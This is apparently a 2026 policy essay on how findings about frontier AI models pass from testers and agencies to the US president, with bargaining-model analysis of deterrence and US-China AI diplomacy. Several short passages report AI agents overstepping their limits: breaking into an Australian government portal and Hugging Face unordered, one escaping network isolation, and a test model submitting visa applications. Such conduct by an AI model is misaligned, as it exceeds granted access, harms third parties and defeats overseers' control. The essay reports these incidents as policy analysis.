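An official who has read a company's email or its test results knows something the president may not. The information usually has to pass through a written report, an agency and a few advisers before he hears it. If each of four handovers passes on 80% of the testers' findings, about 41% of them reach him. Some of that loss is deliberate, since a president has no time for most test results. But the people who filter the results may not know which ones bear on a threat he is about to make.

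### From the test report to the president

Suppose CAISI finds that an unreleased model can take over a common type of network router without help. The testers record what the model did, how often it succeeded and what each attempt cost. Their report can stall at this first step if they treat the result as one finding among dozens, or if they see their job as suggesting fixes to the developer.

The next obstacle is classification. Executive Order 13526, issued in 2009, lets officials classify information that the government owns, produces or controls if its release could damage national security. The order doesn't cover a developer's own test results while they stay inside the company. The same finding can be classified if a government tester makes it, particularly if the test drew on details of government networks or on the NSA's classified cyber threshold. Anthropic could therefore publish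 a result that an NSA analyst would be barred from mentioning in an ordinary email. The Atomic Energy Act restricts information about nuclear weapon design no matter who produces it, but no equivalent law covers AI.

Officials have good reason to classify the router finding, at least until engineers have fixed the weakness. But classified reports are kept on separate computer networks, so a Commerce official without the right clearance and terminal can't open this one. The most sensitive intelligence is divided into compartments, each requiring further approval, so two people with Top Secret clearances may be unable to discuss it with each other. The developer may not get to see the government's findings about its own model either.

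An agency that receives the report may not recognize what it means for foreign policy. Intelligence agencies mainly write about other countries, and Executive Order 12333 restricts what they may collect about "United States persons", a term that covers most American companies. They can accept information that a company volunteers. Still, an analyst who follows Alibaba's models may have no colleague who follows Anthropic's, and a threat assessment requires information on both. The Pentagon's Office of Net Assessment had compared American strength with that of rivals since the 1970s, but Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered its closure in March 2025, pending a plan to rebuild it.

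Advisers then choose what to tell the president, and on AI they disagree. *Inside Trump's new AI playbook* (Curi, 2026) reports that Bessent and Wiles worked behind the scenes for some oversight, including the voluntary model reviews. Sacks and Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, were wary of anything that might slow development or reduce competition. An adviser who fears regulation has a reason to play down an alarming test, and one who wants oversight has a reason to open the meeting with it, so either could mislead the president without saying anything false.

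The president may not connect what he heard in one meeting with a speech he gives a month later. A chief executive who phones the White House, as Jassy did in June, avoids most of these steps, but no tester has checked the claim first.

### How company staff get clearances

People cannot apply for a US security clearance themselves. A government agency, or a contractor that already holds a clearance, has to sponsor them for work that requires secret information. The candidate fills in a long questionnaire about finances, past addresses, travel and foreign contacts. Investigators check the answers, and an adjudicator decides whether the person is a risk.

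The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency, which does most of this vetting, took about eight months on average to process a Top Secret case in 2025. If the best time horizon doubles every four months, it would quadruple while a researcher sponsored by an agency to advise on today's models waited for clearance. Interim clearances can shorten the wait.

People who pass the vetting must also sign a nondisclosure agreement and have a "need to know", meaning the official who holds the information agrees that they need it for a particular task. The need-to-know rule limits what a single spy can steal, but it relies on that official to realize who could use the information. An engineer with a clearance for one agency's contract would not normally see another agency's assessment of Chinese models.

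The company also needs a facility clearance, and it can't sponsor itself for that either. Its senior executives have to pass vetting, and the government examines whether foreign owners could influence the business. Safe Superintelligence, the company officials know least about, sells nothing to the government and so has no obvious sponsor. This makes it among the hardest companies to bring into a classified conversation.

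Some developers have cleared staff. In a court declaration in March 2026, Thiyagu Ramasamy, who runs Anthropic's public-sector business, said that company employees had gone through government vetting and that he knew of no other AI company whose cleared staff had built models for classified environments. OpenAI said around the same time that cleared engineers and safety researchers would support its work for the Pentagon. Google and Microsoft run classified cloud services for the government, so they must have cleared employees too, though not necessarily on the teams that train their best models. These companies don't publish how many cleared researchers they have.

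A clearance mainly lets the government share secrets with the company. An employee who holds one may hear what the NSA thinks of a Chinese model, but the employer still has no duty to tell the NSA about its own models.

### How many researchers could qualify

Only US citizens can hold a full clearance. Agencies occasionally grant a non-citizen with rare skills limited access, up to the Secret level. If the America First Policy Institute is right that more than half of the researchers at top AI companies are foreign nationals, most researchers at those companies could not receive a normal classified briefing.

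The best independent figures support this but don't prove it. The Global AI Talent Tracker, from the Paulson Institute's think tank MacroPolo, studied researchers whose papers were accepted in 2022 by NeurIPS, a selective AI conference. Of those working at American institutions, 37% had taken their first degree in the United States and about 63% abroad, including 38% in China.

The tracker includes universities as well as companies, and people with foreign degrees may be US citizens. By the tracker's numbers, the institute's claim would be false if more than about a fifth of the foreign-educated group had become US citizens, leaving aside foreigners who took their first degree in America. The actual share could easily be above or below a fifth, since many came years ago as doctoral students, but immigrants from India and China often wait a long time for permanent residence. "More than half"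 is therefore plausible, but "a large minority" is a safer description.

The exact share matters less for a presidential briefing than for running a whole laboratory under secrecy rules. A company could brief the White House with three or four cleared people. But if the person who understands the model best is a Canadian or Chinese citizen, an American colleague has to answer officials' questions secondhand.

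### What officials lack and what researchers cannot hear

Officials don't gain technical knowledge by getting a clearance. Financial Express' *Who is Jay Clayton?* reports that Clayton, who now leads the administration's work on AI, made his career in corporate law, financial regulation and prosecution. He also set up a law firm's cybersecurity practice. A lawyer can judge a competent summary, but he depends on its writer to point out, for example, that a low score came from a test with the safeguards switched on.

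Secrecy can also keep researchers from learning what their government knows. An intelligence agency might know that a foreign service is trying to steal a particular model, or that a Chinese laboratory is further behind than its executives claim. The engineers who guard the model usually can't be told how the agency knows, and often can't be told the fact itself. They may then fail to protect the system being targeted, or their company may rush a training run to beat a rival that is far behind. Agencies can write a "tear line" version of a report, which leaves out the sources so that more people can read it. Giving an executive a clearance helps less than it might seem, because executives can't pass secrets on to engineers who lack one.

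Outside testers are in a similar position. Representative Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat, argues that they lack the capacity and clearances to replace government reviews, according to the government-technology news site MeriTalk. He was arguing for his own bill, but his point about clearances is hard to dispute. METR may examine an OpenAI model during training without ever learning how it compares with what the NSA knows about its foreign competitors.

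Loosening the vetting would carry risks. Clearance investigators ask about close foreign contacts because intelligence services approach technology executives.

### Truman and the atomic bomb

American officials have kept a weapon secret from one of the country's leaders before. When Franklin Roosevelt died on April 12, 1945, Harry Truman had been vice president for 82 days and knew almost nothing about the atomic bomb. He had come close to learning about it in 1943, when the Senate committee he led asked about a huge plant in Washington State. Secretary of War Henry Stimson asked him to drop the inquiry, and he did.

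Truman recalls in his memoirs that Stimson mentioned a new explosive of almost unbelievable power to him after his first cabinet meeting as president. James Byrnes, a former adviser to Roosevelt, told him a little more the next day. Truman thus knew about the weapon, but not what it would mean for his diplomacy, when he sharply criticized the Soviet foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, over Poland on April 23. Stimson wrote to Truman the following day to ask for a meeting about a secret that affected foreign relations. On April 25 Stimson and General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, gave him the full account. They expected to have, within about four months, a bomb that could destroy a city.

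The thirteen-day delay probably did little harm. Truman might well have spoken to Molotov just as bluntly after the briefing, and he still had 103 days before the bombing of Hiroshima. But the briefing started deliberations that Truman could not have begun earlier. He agreed to Stimson's proposal for an advisory committee, which recommended by June 1 that the United States use the bomb against Japan.

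The secrecy had kept more from Truman as vice president than from the Soviet Union. Soviet spies had been reporting on the project for years by the time Truman told Joseph Stalin in July that the United States had a new weapon.

The comparison with AI fails on ownership, because private companies build the models. The government had built the bomb itself, so Roosevelt could have told Truman about it at any time, and Stimson could explain the whole program in one meeting. No cabinet secretary today knows what every laboratory has built or can order the companies to say. Another difference is that Truman's briefing stayed accurate for months, because it concerned one weapon with a fairly predictable date. A modern president does have the advantage of seeing what released models do, whereas Truman had no earlier atomic bomb to look at.

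### The Soviet general at the SALT talks

The Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT) between the United States and the Soviet Union began in Helsinki in November 1969. American delegates discussed Soviet missiles using figures from US intelligence. John Newhouse's history of the talks, *Cold Dawn* (1973), describes how Colonel General Nikolai Ogarkov took an American delegate aside and objected. He considered such information the military's business and saw no reason for the Americans to reveal it to the civilians in his own delegation, who included its head, Vladimir Semenov.

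The American negotiators could therefore describe Soviet weapons better than the Soviet diplomats could. The talks continued with American names and numbers for Soviet missiles, and the interim agreement of 1972 froze both sides' land-based launchers without stating how many each had. The Soviet Union supplied official figures for its own forces only in the second round of talks, late in the decade. Ogarkov's secrecy doesn't seem to have prevented an agreement. Leaders in Moscow set the negotiating positions with military advice, so Semenov's ignorance probably mattered less than if he had been free to bargain.

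Ogarkov was withholding knowledge that the state already had, and the Soviet leadership could have overruled him. An American president can't overrule a company in the same way to get its private test results. Part of the episode could still recur. A Chinese negotiator with good intelligence might mention an American model that the American officials at the talks have never heard of, and they would have to decide on the spot whether he was bluffing.

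### The agencies that hold the pieces

CAISI, the NSA and CISA each hold part of the information on American models, and the Justice Department investigates crimes that involve AI.

In July 2026, *Transparency concerns plague AI assessment work in US* (Whitford, 2026) reported "an apparent lack of coordination between civilian and intelligence agencies". The word "apparent" is fair, because companies and policy groups were judging from outside and would have had difficulty seeing good coordination on secret matters. Their complaint is supported by the fact that CISA waited about two months for full access to Mythos Preview while the NSA was already using it.

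By October, Commerce was managing the voluntary reviews, which had covered top models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, Curi's sources said. Someone still has to compare Commerce's test results with what the NSA knows about foreign models before anyone can tell the president who is ahead, and it is unclear whose job that is.

Companies have also struggled to understand the "trusted partner" program, according to The Information's *Confusion Reigns Over White House's AI Whitelist*. The government's own window closes when those partners get a model, so the confusion also makes it harder to tell when officials should expect to see the model.

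On November 5 the Justice Department announced a task force to coordinate its AI cases. It includes the Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI) and the department's National Security Division, according to National Law Review's *The Implications of DOJ’s New Super Intelligence Task Force*. Other parts of the department should tell the task force, on request, when they seek to open an AI investigation. This could bring scattered incidents together in one office. It could also make companies more cautious about what they tell any agency, because information they give to help the government understand a model might reach prosecutors.

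### The Pentagon's break with Anthropic

The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon shows how quickly a channel between a laboratory and its government can close. Anthropic's contract terms barred the use of Claude for mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous lethal weapons, but the Pentagon insisted on being free to use it for any lawful purpose. On February 27, 2026, the president ordered all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth designated the company a supply-chain risk, as Mondaq's *Federal Court Rules Government’s Anthropic Supply Chain Designation Was Unlawful Retaliation* recounts. Military contractors had to cut their commercial ties with Anthropic. Anthropic's staff had started using Mythos Preview three days before the president's order.

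When a contract ends, the government may terminate the facility clearance of a company that no longer needs access to secrets, and employees lose access once the work that required it is over. Employees usually stay eligible for two years, so a new sponsor can restore their access without repeating the whole process. The public accounts of the dispute don't cover whether Anthropic's cleared staff lost access this way.

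Ignorance may have been a cause of the break as well as a result of it. On August 27, Rita Lin, a federal district judge in San Francisco, ruled that the designation was "illegal and baseless" and that the government had retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism. She also found that the Pentagon's risk assessment rested on "a core misunderstanding about how Anthropic's technology works", which the company could easily have corrected. Kelley (2026), in *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*, adds that Lin found no meaningful threat to national security in the company's products.

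An appeals court in Washington took a different view on September 25, in a separate case under a different rule. It ruled two to one that the Pentagon had "ample support" for treating Anthropic as a risk. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the Pentagon had reasonably feared Anthropic might change Claude's design to stop it performing tasks the Pentagon considered necessary, according to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). The Pentagon can therefore keep removing Claude from its systems, though the ruling does not bar the rest of the government from using it. If the Pentagon fears such changes, it would presumably also hesitate to trust what Anthropic told it about an unreleased model.

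Anthropic still briefed senior officials on Mythos Preview during the dispute, and even the NSA, which is part of the Pentagon, was using the model in April. Judge Lin's March 26 order temporarily blocking the government's measures may have made those contacts easier. The dispute could also have encouraged the briefing, since a company in court with the government has a strong reason to show that it cooperates on security. But contacts like these depend on particular people choosing to keep talking, and they leave out officials who would have learned of a model through an ordinary contract.

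### The Super Intelligence Force

Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force on October 4, 2026. It reports to him and to Wiles, according to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026). Its chairman, Clayton, is also Director of National Intelligence, so he already heads the intelligence community and serves as the president's principal intelligence adviser. He can compare a company's account of its models with intelligence on Chinese models and take the result to the president himself, which on paper makes this the most direct route yet from a laboratory to a national leader.

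The vice chairs are Michael; Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission; and Scott Kupor, who directs the government's personnel office. Vance and Hegseth are members, according to Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'*, so the group includes the rival camps. Kupor told Curi that he expected Clayton to monitor the intelligence community closely while the committee stayed in touch with the AI companies.

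The task force adopted its charter at its first official meeting, on October 15. According to Gold (2026), in *White House's AI task force gets to work*, this started a 120-day period, so the deadline is about February 12, 2027.

The charter reportedly asks whether laboratories should be legally required to notify the government of security breaches, hacks and attempts to get around safeguards. CNA's *US's AI task force sets path for study and reviews* lists three committees. The one on reporting and response, under Michael, is developing ways for laboratories to give early warning of such problems. Anthropic would then send its warnings to a senior official of the department that has labelled it a supply-chain risk.

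These plans concern incidents. The task force also commissioned a study from the president's science advisers on cybersecurity, biosecurity and the control of models. The published plans do not include asking companies which unreleased models they have, how capable those models are or how heavily staff use them. Clayton could ask for that information in his talks with the laboratories, and a private understanding might already exist. Any such understanding would presumably be voluntary. NDTV's *Trump's AI Task Force To Commission Report On Technology's Risks* reports that the White House account of the meeting mentioned no new laws or rules, and Gold (2026), in *The national intelligence chief steering AI*, also describes the group as relying on current law.

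The task force began, through its leaders, by warning AI companies in October that "delayed notification" would "not be tolerated" (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*). Its first case was an Anthropic test model that had submitted visa applications.

By November 12 it had moved towards incentives. Officials at that day's meeting urged agencies to limit companies' legal liability for cyber incidents over the next 12 months, according to Shorouk News' *توصية أمريكية لشركات الذكاء الاصطناعي على الإبلاغ عن حوادث الأمن السيبراني*, which relays a Bloomberg report. They feared that the older policy discouraged companies from sharing information. Limiting liability seems sensible, because a company that expects punishment for every breach has less reason to search its old training runs for others. But too generous a limit would let careless companies escape with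 too little punishment.

At the same meeting, Michael reported progress on national standards for reporting safety incidents. CNA's *Trump's AI task force met Thursday, discussed AI-powered cyberattacks* notes that a 2015 law protecting companies that share information about cyber threats was due to expire in December. If Congress lets the law lapse, lawyers may advise companies to share less information while the task force is asking for more.

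Lau and colleagues report that more than two dozen House members have joined a new AI Safety and Innovation Caucus, which plans to use its contacts in industry and the intelligence agencies to find out what happened when an AI system fails. Members of Congress don't need clearances to see classified material, but their staff do.

The White House set up the task force for only 120 days. Unless Trump extends its mandate, Clayton would no longer have a committee through which to question the laboratories after February, though he would still be the president's intelligence adviser.

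## How an outdated picture distorts deterrent signals and threat assessments

A leader with an outdated account of his country's laboratories may think his country weaker or stronger than it is. His rival may or may not share the mistake, and the leader may learn the truth before a negotiation, after it or never. A well-known model of why states fight helps distinguish these cases, although it was meant for leaders who know their own strength.

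### A bargaining model with a badly informed leader

War harms both sides, so two states would do better to agree on its likely outcome in advance and avoid fighting. Fearon (1995) argues in *Rationalist Explanations for War* that they fail to do this partly because leaders know things about their own strength and willingness to fight that their rivals don't, and have reasons to misstate them. A leader may exaggerate to win concessions, or hide a capability so that the rival can't prepare for it. The rival can't learn the truth by asking, because a weak state would give the same answer as a strong one.

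In Fearon's model, two states, A and B, divide a prize worth 1. If they fight, A takes the whole prize with probability p and otherwise gets nothing. (In the earlier sum about deterrence, p was the chance of retaliation.) Fighting costs the two states c_A and c_B. A's average payoff from a fight is p − c_A, so it refuses any smaller share. B's is 1 − p − c_B, so it will let A have up to p + c_B to avoid a fight. Since both costs are above zero, there is always some division that both prefer to war.

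Suppose A would win with probability 0.70 and each side would lose 0.10 by fighting. If both governments know this, both are better off agreeing to any share for A between 0.60 and 0.80 than fighting. In the table, A's real chance stays at 0.70 while one or both governments misjudge it.

| A's estimate of its chance | B's estimate of A's chance | Least A accepts | Most B gives | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
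| 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.80 | Deal between 0.60 and 0.80 |
| 0.55 | 0.70 | 0.45 | 0.80 | Deal between 0.45 and 0.80, possibly a poor one for A |
| 0.85 | 0.70 | 0.75 | 0.80 | Deal, but only between 0.75 and 0.80 |
| 0.85 | 0.60 | 0.75 | 0.70 | No deal |
| 0.55 | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.55 | Deal between 0.45 and 0.55, worse for A than fighting |
| 0.70 | 0.45 | 0.60 | 0.55 | No deal |

If A underrates itself, agreement becomes easier, but A may settle for too little. It might accept 0.50 when fighting would have been worth 0.60 to it.

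Overrating is more dangerous, though A's mistake alone doesn't rule out a deal here. If A's estimate is 0.85 and B knows the truth, they can still agree on a share just under 0.80. A deal becomes impossible only when A's estimate exceeds B's by more than the two sides would lose in total by fighting, which here is 0.20. Nuclear powers would lose so much in a full-scale war that hardly any disagreement about AI could rule out a deal. In a deniable cyber operation, each side might lose only 0.02, so a disagreement of 0.05 would be enough.

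A late correction causes a different problem. Suppose A signs at 0.50 and then learns that its laboratories had already built something that put its chance of winning at 0.70. Fighting is now worth 0.60 to A, more than the agreement gives it. B could prevent a war by raising A's share to 0.60, and probably would if it had known about A's strength all along. But if B didn't know, A's announcement of new strength will sound like a bluff, because a state that had discovered nothing might say the same.

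B may also act before A's position improves. Fearon calls this a commitment problem because a state that expects to become stronger can't bind itself not to use that strength later. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, a post on the forum LessWrong, applies his argument to a race for superintelligence and describes commitment problems as the greater danger. A leader who hasn't heard of the coming model can't start negotiating over it.

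The information lag normally makes a government underrate its own laboratories. Overestimates have other causes, such as a company's sales pitch, a garbled briefing, or a model that the company told officials about and then shelved. The lag also makes a government underrate its rival, and so overrate its own relative position. If American officials are three months behind on both countries, the two errors may roughly cancel out.

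Telling a leader the truth can make war more likely. In the last two rows of the table, B thinks A's chance of winning is 0.45. If A thinks it is 0.55, the two can agree, but if A's advisers correct him to 0.70, they cannot. Fearon's example of the 1904 war between Russia and Japan is similar. Russian leaders were almost certain they would win, while Japan's chief of staff gave his side an even chance if it attacked at once. If "almost certain" means 90%, the two estimates add up to 1.4, so a deal was possible only if the two sides' combined losses from fighting would exceed 0.4 of the value of the prize. Japan had good intelligence on Russian forces and knew how much its own army had improved. It was willing to compromise, but the Russians had no reason to believe what it said about its army. If the Japanese government had underrated its army, it might have settled for less, and there might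 have been no war that year.

So the direction and timing of the error both matter. An underestimate that lasts leads to a poor but peaceful bargain, while one that is corrected after the signing can upset the bargain. These numbers only illustrate the logic, because nobody has a reliable way to convert a better model into a higher chance of winning. A two-month lag would seldom move p by anything like 0.15. Gartzke (1999), in *War Is in the Error Term*, argues that Fearon's conditions are necessary for war but not sufficient, and compares explaining a particular war to explaining why a coin came up heads. An outdated picture could therefore raise the risk of a war without anyone being able to show afterwards that it caused one.

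### Threats that are too weak or exaggerated

Since any state can bluff, Fearon argues, a threat informs a rival only if it involves a sacrifice or risk that a weaker or less determined state would not accept. Examples include moving troops, building weapons and making a public commitment that would embarrass the leader if he backed down. A rival can learn from such a step because a government that knew it was weak would be afraid to take it.

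That reasoning fails when a government misjudges its own strength. A leader who wrongly believes he has a decisive cyber weapon will take the same risks as one who really has it. He may be more convincing than a liar, because he shows no doubt and makes real sacrifices. The rival learns from his actions only what he believes. It may take his confidence as proof and give in to a threat he couldn't carry out, but if its spies have told it that he lacks the weapon, it will hold firm when he expects it to give in.

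A leader who underrates his country's laboratories usually errs by saying nothing about capabilities that could deter a rival. Suppose an unreleased American model could quickly find and repair the weaknesses a rival planned to use against the power grid. A president who knew this could hint that such an attack would fail, while one who didn't might offer a concession to prevent it or threaten a military response too disproportionate to be easily believed. An informed president can also choose to stay silent, because describing a cyber weapon helps the rival defend against it. Outsiders usually can't tell whether a silent president is secretive or uninformed, and the rival may not be able to either.

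### Promises of restraint a leader cannot vouch for

A government needs better information to give an assurance than to make a threat, because a promise that something isn't happening covers every laboratory in the country. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) shows how much could depend on such a promise. It argues that the major powers are already in a standoff it calls Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). Under MAIM, if a state seems about to dominate the others with AI, or to lose control of its AI, its rivals will sabotage the project, and the expectation of sabotage deters each state from seeking dominance.

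The sabotage could start with spying, then escalate to secret tampering with a model's training, open cyberattacks on a data centre's cooling or power supply, and in the worst case missile strikes. Hendrycks and colleagues compare the quieter methods to Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's nuclear enrichment programme. They want it to be common knowledge that each side is ready to sabotage, so that nobody mistakes a limited attack for the start of a war. They also want states to tell destabilizing projects apart from ordinary AI services, through inspections if possible. AI systems might one day carry out the inspections and report only whether a site complied.

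Under MAIM, a project is at risk as soon as any rival believes it is too dangerous. What Hendrycks and colleagues call an intelligence recursion would alarm rivals most. In it, AI systems do all the research needed to build their successors. From outside, a laboratory close to that point could look much like one that uses AI heavily for ordinary coding. The difference is in how the company uses its models internally, and American officials have the least right to information about that.

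Suppose a rival thinks there is a 20% chance that an American company is secretly close to such a recursion, and will sabotage the company if that estimate stays above 15%. The president denies it, and the rival trusts his honesty. If the president would certainly have known about such a project, the denial lowers the estimate to zero. If he would have known only half the time, then in 100 such situations he issues a denial in all 80 without a project and in 10 of the 20 with one. The estimate falls to 10 in 90, or 11%, and the rival holds off. If the president would have known only a quarter of the time, the estimate falls only to 16%, and the rival attacks even though the president believed his own denial.

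In this example, a chance of about 30% that the president would have known is enough, but the rival has to believe the chance is that high. Domestic arrangements for informing the president therefore have some value abroad, provided the rival knows they exist and thinks they work. They would help little if the rival considered the president a liar.

The theory also has weaknesses that a well-informed president couldn't fix. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) notes that such a standoff is stable only if each side can see enough of the other's projects and can sabotage them. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) questions whether large, perhaps state-backed projects would be so easy to hack. If sabotage became very hard, only the threat of missile strikes would remain, which the paper considers dangerously unstable. Hendrycks and colleagues think that protecting American laboratories against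 a superpower's spies is implausible, partly because a double-digit percentage of researchers at most of these companies are Chinese nationals. So their standoff depends partly on laboratories staying easy to spy on. If security improves, rivals will see less for themselves and depend more on what the president tells them.

### A rival whose spies know the laboratory better

Hendrycks and colleagues write that a state needs only one previously unknown flaw in the iPhone or in Slack, a workplace chat program, to spy on most AI companies. They don't demonstrate this, but if they are even roughly right, the Chinese government may have an easier route into an American laboratory than the American government does, because Chinese agencies can ignore the legal limits US intelligence agencies face on spying on American companies.

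In the bargaining model, the outcome depends heavily on what B's spies learn. Suppose they learn that A's real chance is 0.70, but not that A's leader believes it is 0.55. B then has to offer at least 0.60 to be sure of avoiding a fight, which is what a well-informed A would have demanded. The stolen information protects A, because B bases its offer on a strength that A's own leader doesn't know about. If the spies also learn what the leader believes, B can offer 0.45 and expect him to accept. Powell (2006) describes the tradeoff between risk and return that states normally face under uncertainty, where a more generous offer is more likely to avoid a war. A source close to A's leader would spare B that tradeoff. The advisers who brief him therefore have to guard both the AI model and his opinion of it.

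A president can't order the use of a model he hasn't heard of, and a rival that knows this may discount the danger. Even so, the rival's spies can make deterrence work better than the president's ignorance would suggest. The SALT talks, after all, reached an agreement despite Soviet diplomats' ignorance of their own side's missiles.

There is little public evidence that China has this kind of access to unreleased American models. On September 8, 2026, the FBI, NSA and CISA accused Chinese companies including Alibaba and DeepSeek of extracting billions of tokens from American models, potentially with the Chinese government's knowledge, according to The Straits Times' *US’ Bessent warns ‘nothing would matter’ if China wins the AI race*. The companies apparently collected the models' answers in bulk. That can help a developer train a competing model, but it doesn't require getting inside a laboratory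 and mainly reveals what released models can do. The 2023 break-in at OpenAI is closer to this kind of access, although the hacker had no known ties to a state.

### Judging a rival's hidden models by released ones

American officials can't test an unreleased Chinese model, so they usually start by assessing released ones. The Cipher Brief's *The AI Race Won't Be Won by the Best Model* (2026) reports estimates that Chinese open models trail the best American ones by three to six months, though one estimate is closer to seven. It also quotes Carlos Perez of the security firm TrustedSec, who warns that China runs models outsiders can't see, so the real gap "may be smaller or larger than public comparisons suggest".

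The United States' real lead over China equals its lead in released models, plus the time American laboratories hold models before release, minus the time Chinese laboratories do. If the lead in released models is five months and American laboratories hold models for two and a half months, the real lead is seven and a half months when Chinese laboratories release everything immediately. It shrinks to a month and a half if they hold their best models back for six months. An official who looks only at released models judges the lead correctly only if both countries hold models back for the same length of time.

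Chinese companies that publish their models openly may have unreleased models only slightly ahead of their public ones, since they compete for users and reputation. But China's rules don't require them to publish or report everything, and a model built for a state customer might never be released. American officials may assume that Chinese laboratories behave like American ones, partly because American laboratories are the ones they know.

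Knowing about unreleased American models would also help analysts assess Chinese ones. Suppose an intelligence agent reports that a Chinese laboratory has a model that can take over routers without help. An analyst who knows only about released models might dismiss the report as impossible. A colleague who knew that an American company had built such a model three months earlier would take the report more seriously and have an idea of which tests to ask about.

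The error can also lead investigators to blame the wrong country for an attack if they think no American model could have carried it out. If the Hugging Face breach had come in a tense period, a leader might have issued a warning to China before OpenAI realised that its own agents were responsible.

### Why the errors may not matter

However, deterrence between the United States and China still rests mainly on nuclear and conventional forces, and no model now in a laboratory is known to threaten either country's nuclear weapons. Hendrycks and colleagues themselves write that MAIM doesn't displace nuclear deterrence. But they imagine future AI systems that locate hidden missile launchers or submarines, and a president would badly need to know about such a system.

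Conventional forces change slowly as well. The Cipher Brief argues that a lead of a few months is effectively meaningless to a military that needs years to turn AI into a battlefield advantage. By that reasoning, if an official learns about a laboratory's newest model two months late, the model is still years away from affecting conventional combat. Aaron Estes, a former defence and intelligence official, tells the same outlet that once models are good enough, the side that deploys them faster and connects them to its command systems gains more than the side with the better model.

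This argument is strong for armies but much weaker for software. The NSA was using Mythos Preview within weeks of Anthropic's own staff, and banks could use it to search for vulnerabilities without waiting for new doctrine or equipment. In cyber operations, a model may matter most in the months before officials learn about it.

The other objection is that a better briefing would hardly change the words of a leader who only ever says his country is ahead, and a rival that expects such claims will ignore them. In Fearon's terms, they are cheap talk. Leaders' statements in 2026 mostly support this objection, at least where they boasted.

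### What leaders said about American AI in 2026

On July 27, Trump told reporters that the United States was leading China "substantially" in AI (IANS, *US Ahead of China in AI*, 2026). In August he said it led "by a lot" (Prokerala, *US way ahead of China in AI, says Trump*, 2026). He said "very substantially" on September 2 (IANS, *US ‘very substantially’ leading China in AI*) and "by a lot" again at the UN General Assembly (Republic World, *‘Goodbye AI, Hello Super Intelligence’*).

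Anthropic released Fable 5.1 and OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra during those weeks, but his wording hardly changed. One more briefing on an unreleased model probably wouldn't have changed it either. "Substantially" could describe a lead of two months or ten. A hidden Chinese model that matched the best American one would make the claim false, but nobody outside China could easily show that one exists.

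Trump was mostly arguing against regulation or for data centres, and on September 2 he was talking to travel executives. On September 13, when a reporter asked whether the industry should slow down, he said he wanted to keep the lead "because whoever wins AI wins", according to Broadband Breakfast's *Trump Downplays Need to Check AI* (2026). These remarks barely count as deterrent threats, because he wasn't telling Beijing what would happen if it attacked something.

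Boasts may still affect assurance. Bessent said that "nothing would matter" if China pulled away on AI, not even American defence systems or Israel's Iron Dome, according to NDTV Profit's *'Iron Dome Wouldn't Matter If China Wins AI'*. He was arguing against a pause, and the remark reads more like politics than a military estimate. But a Chinese official could apply the same reasoning to an American lead, and the president kept saying that the United States was already ahead and that he meant to keep it there. The NDTV Profit article also quotes Victor Gao of the Centre for China and Globalization, who said that China "will never allow any country in this world to achieve AI dominance". Clayton told the Wall Street Journal in October that "the risk of not being first is high", according to Townhall (2026). If both sides think this way, an exaggerated boast gains little and gives a rival one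 more reason to consider sabotage.

Bessent gave a more precise statement on November 20, the day after Trump and Chinese President Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen. He said the two leaders had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) gives the wording as AI "should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions". The Chinese account was broader and vaguer. Xi said the two countries should ensure AI always stays under human control, according to *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times.

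Trump can vouch for much of Bessent's version because he commands the armed forces and can order them to report on how they use AI. He can't vouch in the same way for companies' AI agents, which have already broken into an Australian government portal and Hugging Face without anyone ordering it. If such an agent got into a Chinese military network, Beijing would probably see an American cyber operation and question the promise about humans. The intrusion would not have involved a military decision, but a Chinese commander might not accept that distinction.

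Xi's broader formula already fails on the American side, since OpenAI's research model got past its network isolation in September. That failure was due more to the technology than to anyone's briefing. No leader, however well informed, could honestly promise that every laboratory's models would stay under control.

### The US-China dialogue on AI

In May 2026, Trump and Xi agreed in Beijing to start an intergovernmental dialogue on AI, according to TAG24's *Beijing urges US to work with China to promote AI governance*. Bessent said the aim was a "protocol", particularly to keep powerful models away from non-state actors. In September, the two leaders agreed in Washington on a channel for communicating about AI incidents. They seemed to agree less on what to call the technology. According to Mint's *US-China AI hotline*, Trump wrote that Xi seemed to like the term "super intelligence", while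 China's foreign ministry said only that it respected the American wording.

On November 10, Bessent told the National Committee on US-China Relations that the dialogue should prevent misunderstandings and let each side warn the other promptly about serious incidents. He also expected the two countries to exchange best practices for testing advanced models "before their release", according to *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) by Sputnik, a Russian state outlet. An exchange limited to pre-release testing would miss models that are used only internally, and American testing may miss them too.

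The Shenzhen summit nine days later added little detail. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports that Trump said the two leaders had discussed superintelligence without defining it. Both sides promised more cooperation on AI, according to the Chinese account in The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*, but they announced no major breakthrough. If the leaders haven't agreed on what superintelligence means, neither can easily catch the other in a false statement about it, which again supports the objection that the signals are too vague to be wrong.

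The incident channel is more specific and so more exposed to bad information. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, said in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* that both governments would first need domestic systems that make companies report serious incidents, and would then have to agree on when to tell each other. He thought an autonomous agent getting into websites in the other country without permission would be a likely trigger. According to *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026), from the Greek technology publication InfoCom, it was still unclear in late September which incidents would justify using the channel and what each side would share.

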